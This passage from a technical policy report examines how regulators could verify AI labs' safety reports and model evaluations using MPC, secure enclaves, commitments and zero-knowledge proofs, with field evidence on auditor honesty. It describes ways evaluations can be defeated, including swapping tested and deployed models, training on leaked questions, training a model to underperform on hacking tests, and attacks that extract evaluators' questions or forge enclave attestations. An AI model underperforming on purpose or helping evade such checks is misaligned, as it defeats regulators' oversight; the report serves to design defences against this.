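The best evidence that confidentiality raised participation comes from Boston, where the same pledge had produced no usable data before MPC, and the people involved give specific reasons why. But the university also spent two years holding workshops and winning over executives, so the participation can't be attributed to cryptography alone. Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* treats the more than 200 employers who joined the compact as proof that privacy encourages collaboration, but signing the compact is not the same as sending data. In Estonia, secrecy mattered a great deal to companies in the political debate, yet they ended up reporting to an ordinary database.

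The evidence that confidentiality made entries more accurate is much weaker. None of these projects compared entries made with and without MPC, or checked a sample against the original records. In Denmark, confidentiality could plausibly have had an effect, since farmers who feared Danisco might otherwise have disguised their bids. But apart from that fear, those farmers already wanted to bid truthfully. The table compares the positions of these farmers and the other participants with that of AI labs reporting incidents.

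| Case | Participants | Who loses by entering the truth | What a false entry runs up against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction | 1,229 farmers | Almost nobody | The farmer gets a worse deal |
| Estonian invoices | 80,000 companies | Companies that evade tax | The trading partner's declaration |
| Boston pay data | 134 employers in 2021 | Almost nobody | Warnings about implausible values |
| Massachusetts forms | 1,526 usable forms in 2026 | Few employers, as only totals are public | The copy filed with the federal government |
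| AI incident counts | About five labs | Labs with many incidents | Nothing, unless the regulator adds a check |

The labs' position most resembles that of the Estonian companies that evaded tax. But when an AI model does something dangerous inside a lab, there is usually no second company with its own record of the event and an interest in reporting it. Comparing the labs' entries would not help, because each lab knows nothing about the others' incidents. The small number of labs adds to the problem, since one of five labs can account for most of the incidents, whereas one of 134 employers can rarely change the overall result much.

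Some safety data can be checked against another company's records. If a lab rents its computing power, the cloud company knows how much it supplied, and the regulator could use MPC to check whether the lab's figure matches the cloud company's without seeing either. This would work less well than matching VAT invoices, because a buyer who claims back VAT has a reason to declare every purchase, whereas a cloud company gains nothing by contradicting a large customer. A match would also confirm only how much computing the lab bought, not what the lab used it for.

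## Confidential evaluation of AI models: trials and costs

A cloud company's records can show how much computing a lab bought, but no outsider has a record of how well the lab's models can break into computer networks. An evaluator has to test the models to find out, while the lab keeps its weights secret. The evaluator keeps its questions secret too, because a lab can train its model on leaked questions, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a frontier lab that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the best score.

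Some evaluators send their questions to the lab's servers and rely on a contract to keep the questions out of future training. A few who work closely with a lab, almost as employees, get direct access to the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its questions secret. Secure enclaves, like MPC, can protect both the questions and the weights. They are far faster than MPC, but they require trust in the companies that make and run the hardware.

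### Running a model on shares

Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition, which suits secret sharing. Suppose a test question enters the model as the number 6, and two servers hold it as the shares 81 and 25, keeping only the last two digits as before. To multiply the number by a weight of 7, each server multiplies its own share by 7, without exchanging any messages with the other. They get 67 and 75, which add up to the correct answer, 42.

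If the weights are secret too, the servers have to exchange masked numbers, but each number needs only one mask, no matter how many multiplications it is used in. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 17 million multiplications. Once the servers have exchanged the masked weights, each server sends only 4,096 numbers to complete those multiplications.

Nonlinear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, come between these layers. Suppose the numbers from 50 to 99 represent negative ones, so that 96 means −4. After dropping any hundreds digit, the shares 61 and 43 add up to 4, which is positive, while 61 and 35 add up to 96, which is negative. The share 61 doesn't reveal the sign by itself, and neither server can compute its part of the answer alone. The servers have to go through the digits together and check for carries. Softmax, which turns a list of scores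 into proportions, also needs exponentials and a division. According to *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (2024), BERT-base, a small language model, uses softmax 2.36 million times, which takes 300 rounds of messages.

Newer systems prepare for these steps in advance. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a dealer picks a random mask for every intermediate value and gives each of two servers a share of the mask and a key. The servers reveal the sum of the value and its mask, which looks random. Each server then uses its key to turn that sum into a share of the answer to a question such as whether the hidden value is negative. This step needs no further messages, but each key can be used only once, so every run of the model needs a new set. Even so, nonlinear steps and rescaling took 42 percent of the running time on BERT-base,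 down from 56 percent in the system it was designed to improve.

*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes semi-honest security as the common assumption. In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a three-server system that also withstands one malicious server. The table shows the resources each system uses for one pass through a model, in which the model processes 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the next one.

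| System | Model | Servers | Security | Preparation | Run | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Two, with one GPU each | Semi-honest | 6.6 s | 10.6 s | 160 GB of keys |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Three, with 16-core processors | Semi-honest | 160 s | 9.7 s | 20.6 GB sent |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Three, with 16-core processors | One malicious server | 274 s | 39.3 s | 36.7 GB sent |

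Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights, more than 60 times as many as this version of GPT-2, so the GPU system is much faster relative to model size. Malicious security made the run four times as long, but the total time, including preparation, less than doubled. The gap may narrow further with *SMASH*, which Lv, Zhang and colleagues presented in August 2026 and which runs up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier frameworks with malicious security. In 2025, however, Cheng and colleagues considered it impractical to run modern large language models under any cryptographic protocol.

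### A thousand questions

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 64 tokens each, and the model answers each with a single letter. On the system that Ma and colleagues tested, this would take 1,000 passes of 17.2 seconds each, or just under five hours. At 2 dollars an hour per GPU, the run would cost about 20 dollars. The servers would also use up 160,000 gigabytes of keys.

Written answers are much slower and more expensive because the model needs another pass for every token it writes. The measured times for 16, 32 and 64 tokens lie on a straight line, which suggests that a pass that reads only one new token would take about 8.4 seconds, including the preparation. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take 28 minutes, and a thousand such answers would take nearly 20 days and cost about 1,900 dollars.

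These are low estimates. Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public by default and hide only the question, whereas a lab would insist on hiding both. A real network would also add delay. They calculate that a run of BERT-base, which took 1.1 seconds in their test, would take 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. Frontier models are also far larger. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would cost about $240,000 to test. A frontier lab could afford that, and the questions could be divided among many pairs of servers.

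Splitting up the work doesn't help when the test is one long task, because each token depends on those before it. An evaluator may have to let a model work for hours to find out whether it can break into a network. If an attempt takes a million tokens, even the eight-billion-weight model would need 97 days under MPC. MPC can therefore handle a short quiz on dangerous knowledge, but not yet the long tests of dangerous skills that a regulator probably cares about more.

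In a medical trial, MPC protected both a model and its test data. Microsoft's *EzPC* describes using a Stanford University model with seven million weights to look for lung disease in 500 chest X-rays from another institution. Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as usual. The whole test took five days and cost less than $100.

Any office computer can add up incident counts in a moment, without the methods needed to evaluate models confidentially. Malicious security would add almost no computation in practice, so the argument for accepting semi-honest security to save computation is weakest for the simplest safety data.

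Semi-honest security uses fewer resources for a model test, but a lab that runs one of the two servers could change its score by announcing a false share, just as it could distort a total with a false subtotal. The evaluator could instead ask two independent bodies to run the servers. The dealer would still have to be independent of both, because anyone who knows the masks can subtract them from the public numbers and read the data.

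Some protocols give up part of the protection for speed. In permutation-based protocols, one party sees the model's intermediate values in shuffled order. Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* describes how that party can recover the evaluator's question if it knows the weights, as a lab would. The party tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the question until the intermediate values match, then moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 60-token question takes at most six million guesses. A lab could use this method to collect the evaluator's secret questions.

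### How an enclave stands in for the trusted party

Inside a secure enclave, the model runs on ordinary, unshared data. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the machine's operator cannot read. This hides the data, but the lab and the evaluator must also be able to check which program will use it.

Attestation gives them that information. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates that vouch for the key. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes, and each party then checks three things before sending any data:

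- The signature comes from a genuine chip.
- The report contains a random number that the party has just chosen, so it isn't an old report.
- The hashes match those of the software that the party has agreed to. Anyone can work out the expected hashes by rebuilding the software from its public source code.

The report also contains a new encryption key that the enclave generated. Each party encrypts its data with this key, so only that enclave can decrypt it.

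Yao's two millionaires could use an enclave to compare their fortunes. They would both read a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. They would check that the enclave's hash matches the program's, then send in their numbers. This is very close to the ideal trusted party, and it doesn't depend on either of them following a protocol faithfully, because neither can change the program once it is running. Instead, they have to trust the chip's manufacturer, assume that it won't conspire with the company that runs the machine, and rely on the software having no security holes.

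An evaluation is harder to arrange because both sides bring code as well as data, and the code may contain trade secrets. PySyft, a software library from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets each side read and approve the other's code before it runs. If the lab hides part of its code, a companion tool can confirm that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, which do arithmetic and cannot send anything out of the enclave.

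Enclaves slow a model down very little if they include a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) measured a performance loss of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100. Enclaves that use only a CPU are much slower, mainly because the CPU itself is slower than a GPU. Compared with an unprotected GPU, a small language model tested in *SpliTEE* (2026) ran 14 times slower in a CPU enclave and 13 times slower on the same kind of CPU without an enclave.

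*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B in a CPU-only enclave at Amazon, using a compressed version of the model to save memory. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of CPU cores without the enclave and 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Per 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost $5.80, the CPU without the enclave $2.61 and the GPU $0.12. By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the CPU without the enclave.

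The next table applies these speeds to the 1,000 written answers, assuming the GPU enclave runs 8 percent slower. The rows come from different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Time per token | 1,000 answers of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPU without protection | 0.005 s | 17 minutes |
| GPU enclave | 0.005 s | 18 minutes |
| Processor-only enclave | 0.54 s | 30 hours |
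| Semi-honest MPC on two GPUs | 8.4 s | 20 days |

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute rehearsed this kind of evaluation using a public model and public questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that OpenMined and its partners ran GPT-2 on five rows of biology data in an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest of the time was spent agreeing what to run. Both sides could see the model's full architecture, which would be unacceptable for a secret model.

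In November 2026, a larger group published a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The questions came from a reserve, never processed by any model, of AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit evaluator, handled the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

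The AILuminate test ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor. The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out for such evaluations has seven steps:

1. The lab gathers its weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
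3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or questions to write code against.
5. Each side uploads its real code and data, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

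The trial shows that two organisations can complete such an evaluation, but the paper gives no scores for Gemini and no running times. As in 2024, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

Trask and colleagues also acknowledge several gaps. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, because Gemini depended on proprietary code that would have been too much work to replace with open-source functions. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

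An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that runs the machine. Here that company was also the lab under test, and it supplied the hidden code and verified the attestation. The arrangement still gives good protection against accidental leaks, such as an engineer adding stored questions to the next training run, and these are a large part of the problem. It would be weaker against a lab determined to see the questions. An evaluator could get stronger protection from the same technology by using another company's cloud and attestation service.

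### When someone opens the machine

Attestation also fails if an attacker can get past the chip's protection. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks, including BadRAM, which researchers presented in May 2025. The attacker alters a memory module so that two addresses lead to the same location, then uses the second address to reach data the chip is supposed to protect. AMD released a firmware update in response. Later in 2025, other researchers placed a cheap device between a processor and its memory and recovered keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that isn't running in an enclave. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against people who can tamper with the hardware.

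This is a reasonable answer for a customer who rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator when the lab being tested owns the data centre.

Updates help with known flaws, because the attestation shows which version of the software is running and an evaluator can refuse an old one. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes a result harder to fake, since an attacker would have to break every enclave the evaluator relies on. But it also makes leaks more likely, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the weights and the questions.

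### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even a perfect enclave will run whichever weights the lab loads into it. A hospital that tests a model before buying it, as in the X-ray trial, has some protection because it will notice if the product performs worse than the model it tested. A regulator faces the opposite risk, that the lab may test a less capable model than the one it uses. The 2024 pilot could not address this because GPT-2 was only a stand-in. Beers and Toner mention that future versions could include checks against switching models.

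The Gemini trial didn't settle the question either. AVERI could ask which software the enclave was running, but the trial included no check that the weights Google uploaded were the ones its customers use. Google had little reason to switch them for a demonstration, but a lab whose permission to release a model depended on the score might have one. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is publicly sold, an evaluator could send harmless questions to both the uploaded and public versions and compare the answers. This wouldn't work for a model the lab uses only in-house.

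Attestable Audits is the only one of these projects designed to link the audited model to the one customers use. The enclave that runs the audit publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model, questions and audit code. The lab also serves customers from enclaves, each of which checks the hash of its loaded model against the audit record and stops if they don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. Zero-knowledge proofs could do a similar job without special hardware, but they are orders of magnitude slower.

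Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on a public model, which showed that a lab could make this connection but not that any lab has. In their prototype, the audited and deployed models could score differently even without cheating. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, while the full model on the GPU scored 58.9 percent, partly because of the compression. The design lets a lab audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that one came from the other. If a regulator treated scores below 55 percent as safe, the compressed model would pass and the full one would fail.

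The customers' enclaves also protect only the people who use them. A lab can keep a second, more capable copy of the model on ordinary machines for its own staff, and no customer's attestation would reveal it.

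## Tying a report to the real model and records

If lab C enters 3 incidents instead of 13, MPC leaves no record of that entry. A commitment would create a record without revealing the number. Lab C hashes its entry, producing the same kind of fingerprint that enclaves use to identify software, and gives the hash to the regulator. If an inspector finds 13 incidents a year later, they can ask lab C what it entered. Lab C can admit that it entered 3 or refuse to answer, but it cannot convincingly claim that it entered 13, because 13 produces a different hash.

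The lab hashes its entry together with a long random number that it keeps secret. If it hashed an entry of 3 by itself, the regulator could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

A commitment made on reporting day preserves only what the lab chose to report. Committing earlier, when an incident happens or a model finishes training, is more useful because no one yet knows which answer will be convenient. The lab can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each later report, showing that it computed the report from the committed data.

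### An incident log that nobody can rewrite

Suppose lab A keeps an incident log. Every evening it hashes the day's entries together with the previous evening's hash and sends the result to the regulator. Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so changing an entry from January would change every hash since then, and the regulator already has those. At the end of the quarter, the log contains 12 entries marked serious. Lab A has to prove that the count it contributes to the joint total equals that number, so it cannot produce a valid proof if it submits 2.

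The log also stops managers from quietly reclassifying ten incidents the week before the protocol runs. They would have to add ten dated corrections, and the regulator could ask for the count with and without them.

If each entry records what the model did, how long it ran before someone stopped it and what it damaged, the regulator can write its own definition of a serious incident and ask how many entries meet it. It can also change the definition later and ask again about the old entries.

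All this depends on what people write in the log. An engineer can mark a serious incident as minor on the day it happens, although the description stays fixed and an inspector can dispute the label later. The lab can also keep two logs and commit to the one that omits incidents. If nobody records an incident, proofs about the log will still be valid. A permanent log could make omissions more common, because staff who know they can't soften an entry later may choose not to write one. They also have until the next hash to leave something out, which is a few hours if the lab commits daily and three months if it commits quarterly.

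### ZKAudit from commitment to answer

The same approach works for models and training data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit for labs that want to keep both secret. It works as follows:

1. The lab commits to each training example separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. It uses a public source of random numbers to decide the order in which the model will see the examples. If the lab could choose the order, it could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
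3. It trains the model, starting from random or public weights. For each batch of examples, it proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed examples.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a question about the data or the weights, such as whether any training image closely resembles a certain photograph.
6. The lab publishes the answer with a proof that it computed the answer from the committed data and weights.

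Anyone can check the proofs later without the lab's help.

To make such a proof, the lab has to express the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. Division doesn't fit this form, so the lab supplies the answer and the proof confirms it. To divide a by c and round to the nearest whole number, the lab supplies a result b and a remainder r that satisfy

2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

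For 17 divided by 5, this gives 39 = 10b + r, so b must be 3 and r must be 9. If the lab claimed the answer was 4, r would have to be −1, which the rule forbids. Training a model takes an enormous number of such steps, so the proofs are slow to make but quick to check.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on small models. They used versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights in its standard form, and a film recommender with about one million.

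| Task | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Prove one training step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds, depending on precision |
| Prove one training step on one film rating | 3 to 24 seconds, depending on precision |
| Check either proof | 10 milliseconds or less |
| Prove the training of an image classifier | From $282, for accuracy within 1 percent of normal |
| Compare 1,020 training images with a copyrighted one | $108 |
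| Check whether the recommender suppresses a film | $0.42 to $10.59 |
| Train the recommender twice to test the effect of a change | $8,456 |

They also estimated that, for one image model, sending the data that semi-honest MPC requires would cost $475,234, while the ZKAudit proofs would cost $2,417. A lab that already holds all the data doesn't need to split it into shares, so it can train as usual and prove the result. For a report from a single lab, semi-honest MPC offers no more than an email would, while a proof from committed data costs less than MPC and provides a real check on the lab.

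ZKAudit hides the model's weights but reveals its architecture. It also doesn't detect doctored training data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a complete audit needs other tools to establish that the input data is valid.

### Proving a language model's answers

Proofs for large language models were impractical until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a run of the same model on another system, zkLLM.

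Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion for each token. The proof hides the weights. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each, and by default it proves the one token that follows each passage. Making the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

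At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about two and a half hours, even if each question filled all 1,024 tokens. Semi-honest MPC would need nearly five hours and two GPUs for questions one-sixteenth as long on a model with one-fiftieth as many weights.

The lab does have to see the auditor's questions, which MPC would hide. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) limits the harm by having the lab commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions. The lab can't retrain the committed model on them, but it could train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new questions each time. The prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model, but it doesn't yet prove the whole computation. The security proof allows the lab to be malicious but assumes that the auditor, which has less reason to cheat,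 is semi-honest.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Its proofs cover every token of a reply and the point where the reply stops. With FlashProve, by contrast, a lab could cut off a reply before the dangerous part, and the shortened reply would still pass. But Sable is meant for models with public weights, because about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

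Both systems also prove results about a slightly different model from the original. GPUs normally use rounded decimals, and the results can vary with the order of the additions, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time, and FlashProve's 91 to 93 percent. A lab that proves a test score for the whole-number version but serves the original creates the same gap between the tested and served models as the enclave audits did with their compressed model. To avoid this, the lab would have to serve the version it tested.

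Spot checks take much less computation than complete proofs. In the method from *Towards Verifiable AI*, the lab commits to every intermediate value in a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The user can check the path in about 12 milliseconds. But the lab has to reveal the weights on that path too, and the user will not notice a change elsewhere in the network.

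### Holding labs to their entries in MPC

When several labs combine their data, no lab can compute the result alone and prove it, so the check has to happen inside MPC. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Arc that does this. In its example, a group of banks trains a shared model on private customer data. If the model later makes a suspicious decision, a customer may want to know whose data caused it, but a bank could hide its role by entering different data in the audit.

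Arc requires each party to commit to its data before training. The servers that train the model sign a receipt that links the commitments to the finished model, and each customer gets an extended receipt with every decision. In an audit, the parties enter their data again, and the servers check it against the commitments. This works even if parties are malicious, as long as at least one server in each MPC computation is honest.

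The obvious way to check the data is to hash it again inside MPC, but this is slow. Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial instead. Suppose lab A committed to monthly incident counts of 3, 5 and 4, and now enters 0, 1 and 1. The servers pick a random number β and use their shares to compute

0β + 1β² + 1β³

Lab A then has to prove that its committed counts give the same value, but they give 3β + 5β² + 4β³. With β = 10, the new entries give 1,100 and the committed counts give 4,530. Two different lists of three counts can agree for at most three values of β, and the servers choose β from a range so large that they will almost certainly detect the change. Each server can do its part without exchanging messages. The real protocol also adds a random mask so that the result reveals nothing about the counts.

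The table shows how much time the check adds to training with three semi-honest servers on a local network. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the times for BERT from shorter runs.

| Model | Weights | Training in MPC | Added by Arc | Added by ordinary hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s |
| Digit recognition | 431,000 | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h |
| Image recognition | 3.9 million | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h |
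| BERT | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days |

The receipt for each decision is only 720 bytes. If a party enters different data during the audit or stops partway through, the protocol identifies that party, so a regulator would know which lab to fine.

The check would add negligible overhead for a few incident counts, so a regulator that uses MPC for quarterly totals has little reason to leave it out. But Arc only confirms that a lab enters the same data twice, so lab A would still pass if it had committed to 0, 1 and 1 in the first place.

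### Was the model trained as the lab reports?

A regulator may also want to know what data and how much computing went into a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes far longer, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the last. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image model. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

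*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking a sample of the training steps. The lab saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next copy. If a lab has falsified 1 percent of 10,000 intervals, repeating 300 of them would give the verifier a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was falsified. If the lab has falsified only one interval, the chance is 3 percent, and one interval may be enough to train a model on a small set of documents about pathogens.

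The verifier needs to see the training data to repeat the steps, and labs want to avoid giving that access. The verifier would have to work in a secure facility or use an enclave.

A lab's training records can also be checked against saved copies of the model, because a model temporarily does unusually well on data it was recently trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses this effect. If a saved copy does no better on the data the lab says it just used than on unfamiliar data, the lab's record is probably false. The lab also commits to its random numbers in advance. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught all the known attacks on earlier methods.

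Showing that a lab did not use certain data is harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains a model on private data before starting the declared training run. A verifier can test whether the first saved weights look random, as they should if the model is new. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to provide formal guarantees that a lab did not use particular data, whereas most statistical methods can only find signs that it did.

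A more basic problem is that the lab makes all these commitments itself. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that a lab could commit to a consistent record of a training run that never took place. They propose that an auditor install devices on the cables between the lab's machines to hash the traffic during training. The auditor later picks a training step, and the lab has to prove that the recorded step would have produced the traffic that was hashed.

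Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. An earlier estimate was that zero-knowledge proofs of training would increase the cost about 500,000 times. Nobody has built the system yet. They expect a working proof of concept to take about three years, and list 13 problems to solve along the way. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are increasingly important for frontier models. The devices would also miss traffic within a machine and any training run in a different building.

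### Evidence from outside the lab

A commitment becomes much more useful when the regulator can compare it with something the lab does not control. For computing, this could be a meter on the lab's chips or a bill from its cloud company. Suppose the bill shows that lab A used 100 units of computing in a quarter, and lab A can account for 70 of them with records of training runs and customer use. It has to explain the other 30, which could have gone into an undeclared model. This works for training runs because they use a lot of computing, but it would not reveal a safety incident that lasted ten minutes.

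Evidence of incidents has to come from people or from records of what the model did. A customer who receives dangerous instructions from a model can send them to the regulator. If the model's reply came with a proof that the lab's model wrote it, the lab can't deny it. The regulator can then ask the lab to show that its log contains a matching entry for that day.

Customers don't see what happens when a lab uses a model in-house, but the lab's staff may. If an engineer tells the regulator about an incident that happened on 3 March, the regulator can ask the lab to open its log for that day. The lab can't add the incident after learning of the complaint, because it submitted a hash of the log that evening. Without the hash, it could write a new entry and claim it had recorded the incident all along.

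Random inspections can also help the regulator estimate how many incidents are missing from the log. Suppose inspectors search lab A's raw machine records for a random selection of days and find ten serious incidents, of which six are in the log. This suggests that the log contains about 60 percent of all incidents, so if it has 12 entries for the quarter, the true number is about 20. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten incidents. It also assumes that the inspectors are as likely to find an unlogged incident as a logged one. If the lab has tried to hide some incidents, the true number is probably higher. The lab could have deleted the machine records too, unless its systems committed to them automatically.

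### Do proofs replace trust?

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their audits "trustless", and for the computation itself this is nearly true. The version of ZKAudit they use relies on public numbers that more than 75 participants generated together, and is secure if at least one of them was honest. Software errors are another possible weakness. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers used a proof checker to verify the protocol but not the programs that carry it out, which they only tested.

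The regulator still has to trust that the lab committed to the real model and records. As with an enclave, a lab can prove a hacking score of 44 percent for a weak model and give its own engineers a stronger one. Requiring a proof for everything the engineers do would expose this, but it would take 70 to 95 times as much computing, which is far too much. The regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample of the engineers' work if it had an independent record of that work to sample from.

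Anyone relying on the report also has to trust the test. Having the lab commit to a model before it sees the auditor's questions prevents it from training the model on them, but it could already have trained the model to do badly on anything that looks like a hacking test. The proof of the low score would still be valid. Even without this trick, a model that fails a written test may succeed when it has software tools and a week to work. People who understand the test have to judge whether a score of 44 percent means that a model is safe, and they may need to see more of the model than a proof reveals.

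## What makes regulated firms report truthfully: field evidence

The people who check a lab's tests and records for a regulator may have their own reasons to distort what they find. Some of the best evidence on how to keep them honest comes from textile mills in western India.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, when doing one properly at a textile mill cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently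 skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors, left 240 under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
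- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' on average. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

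Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some plants still under the old rules, without having told the auditors that rechecks were possible. For dust and soot, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

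| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. At plants under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. The same firms reported differently depending on who hired and checked them, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

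When the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new rules. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Truthful reports probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because those plants were the most likely to face serious penalties. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding the limit by less than half, but usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

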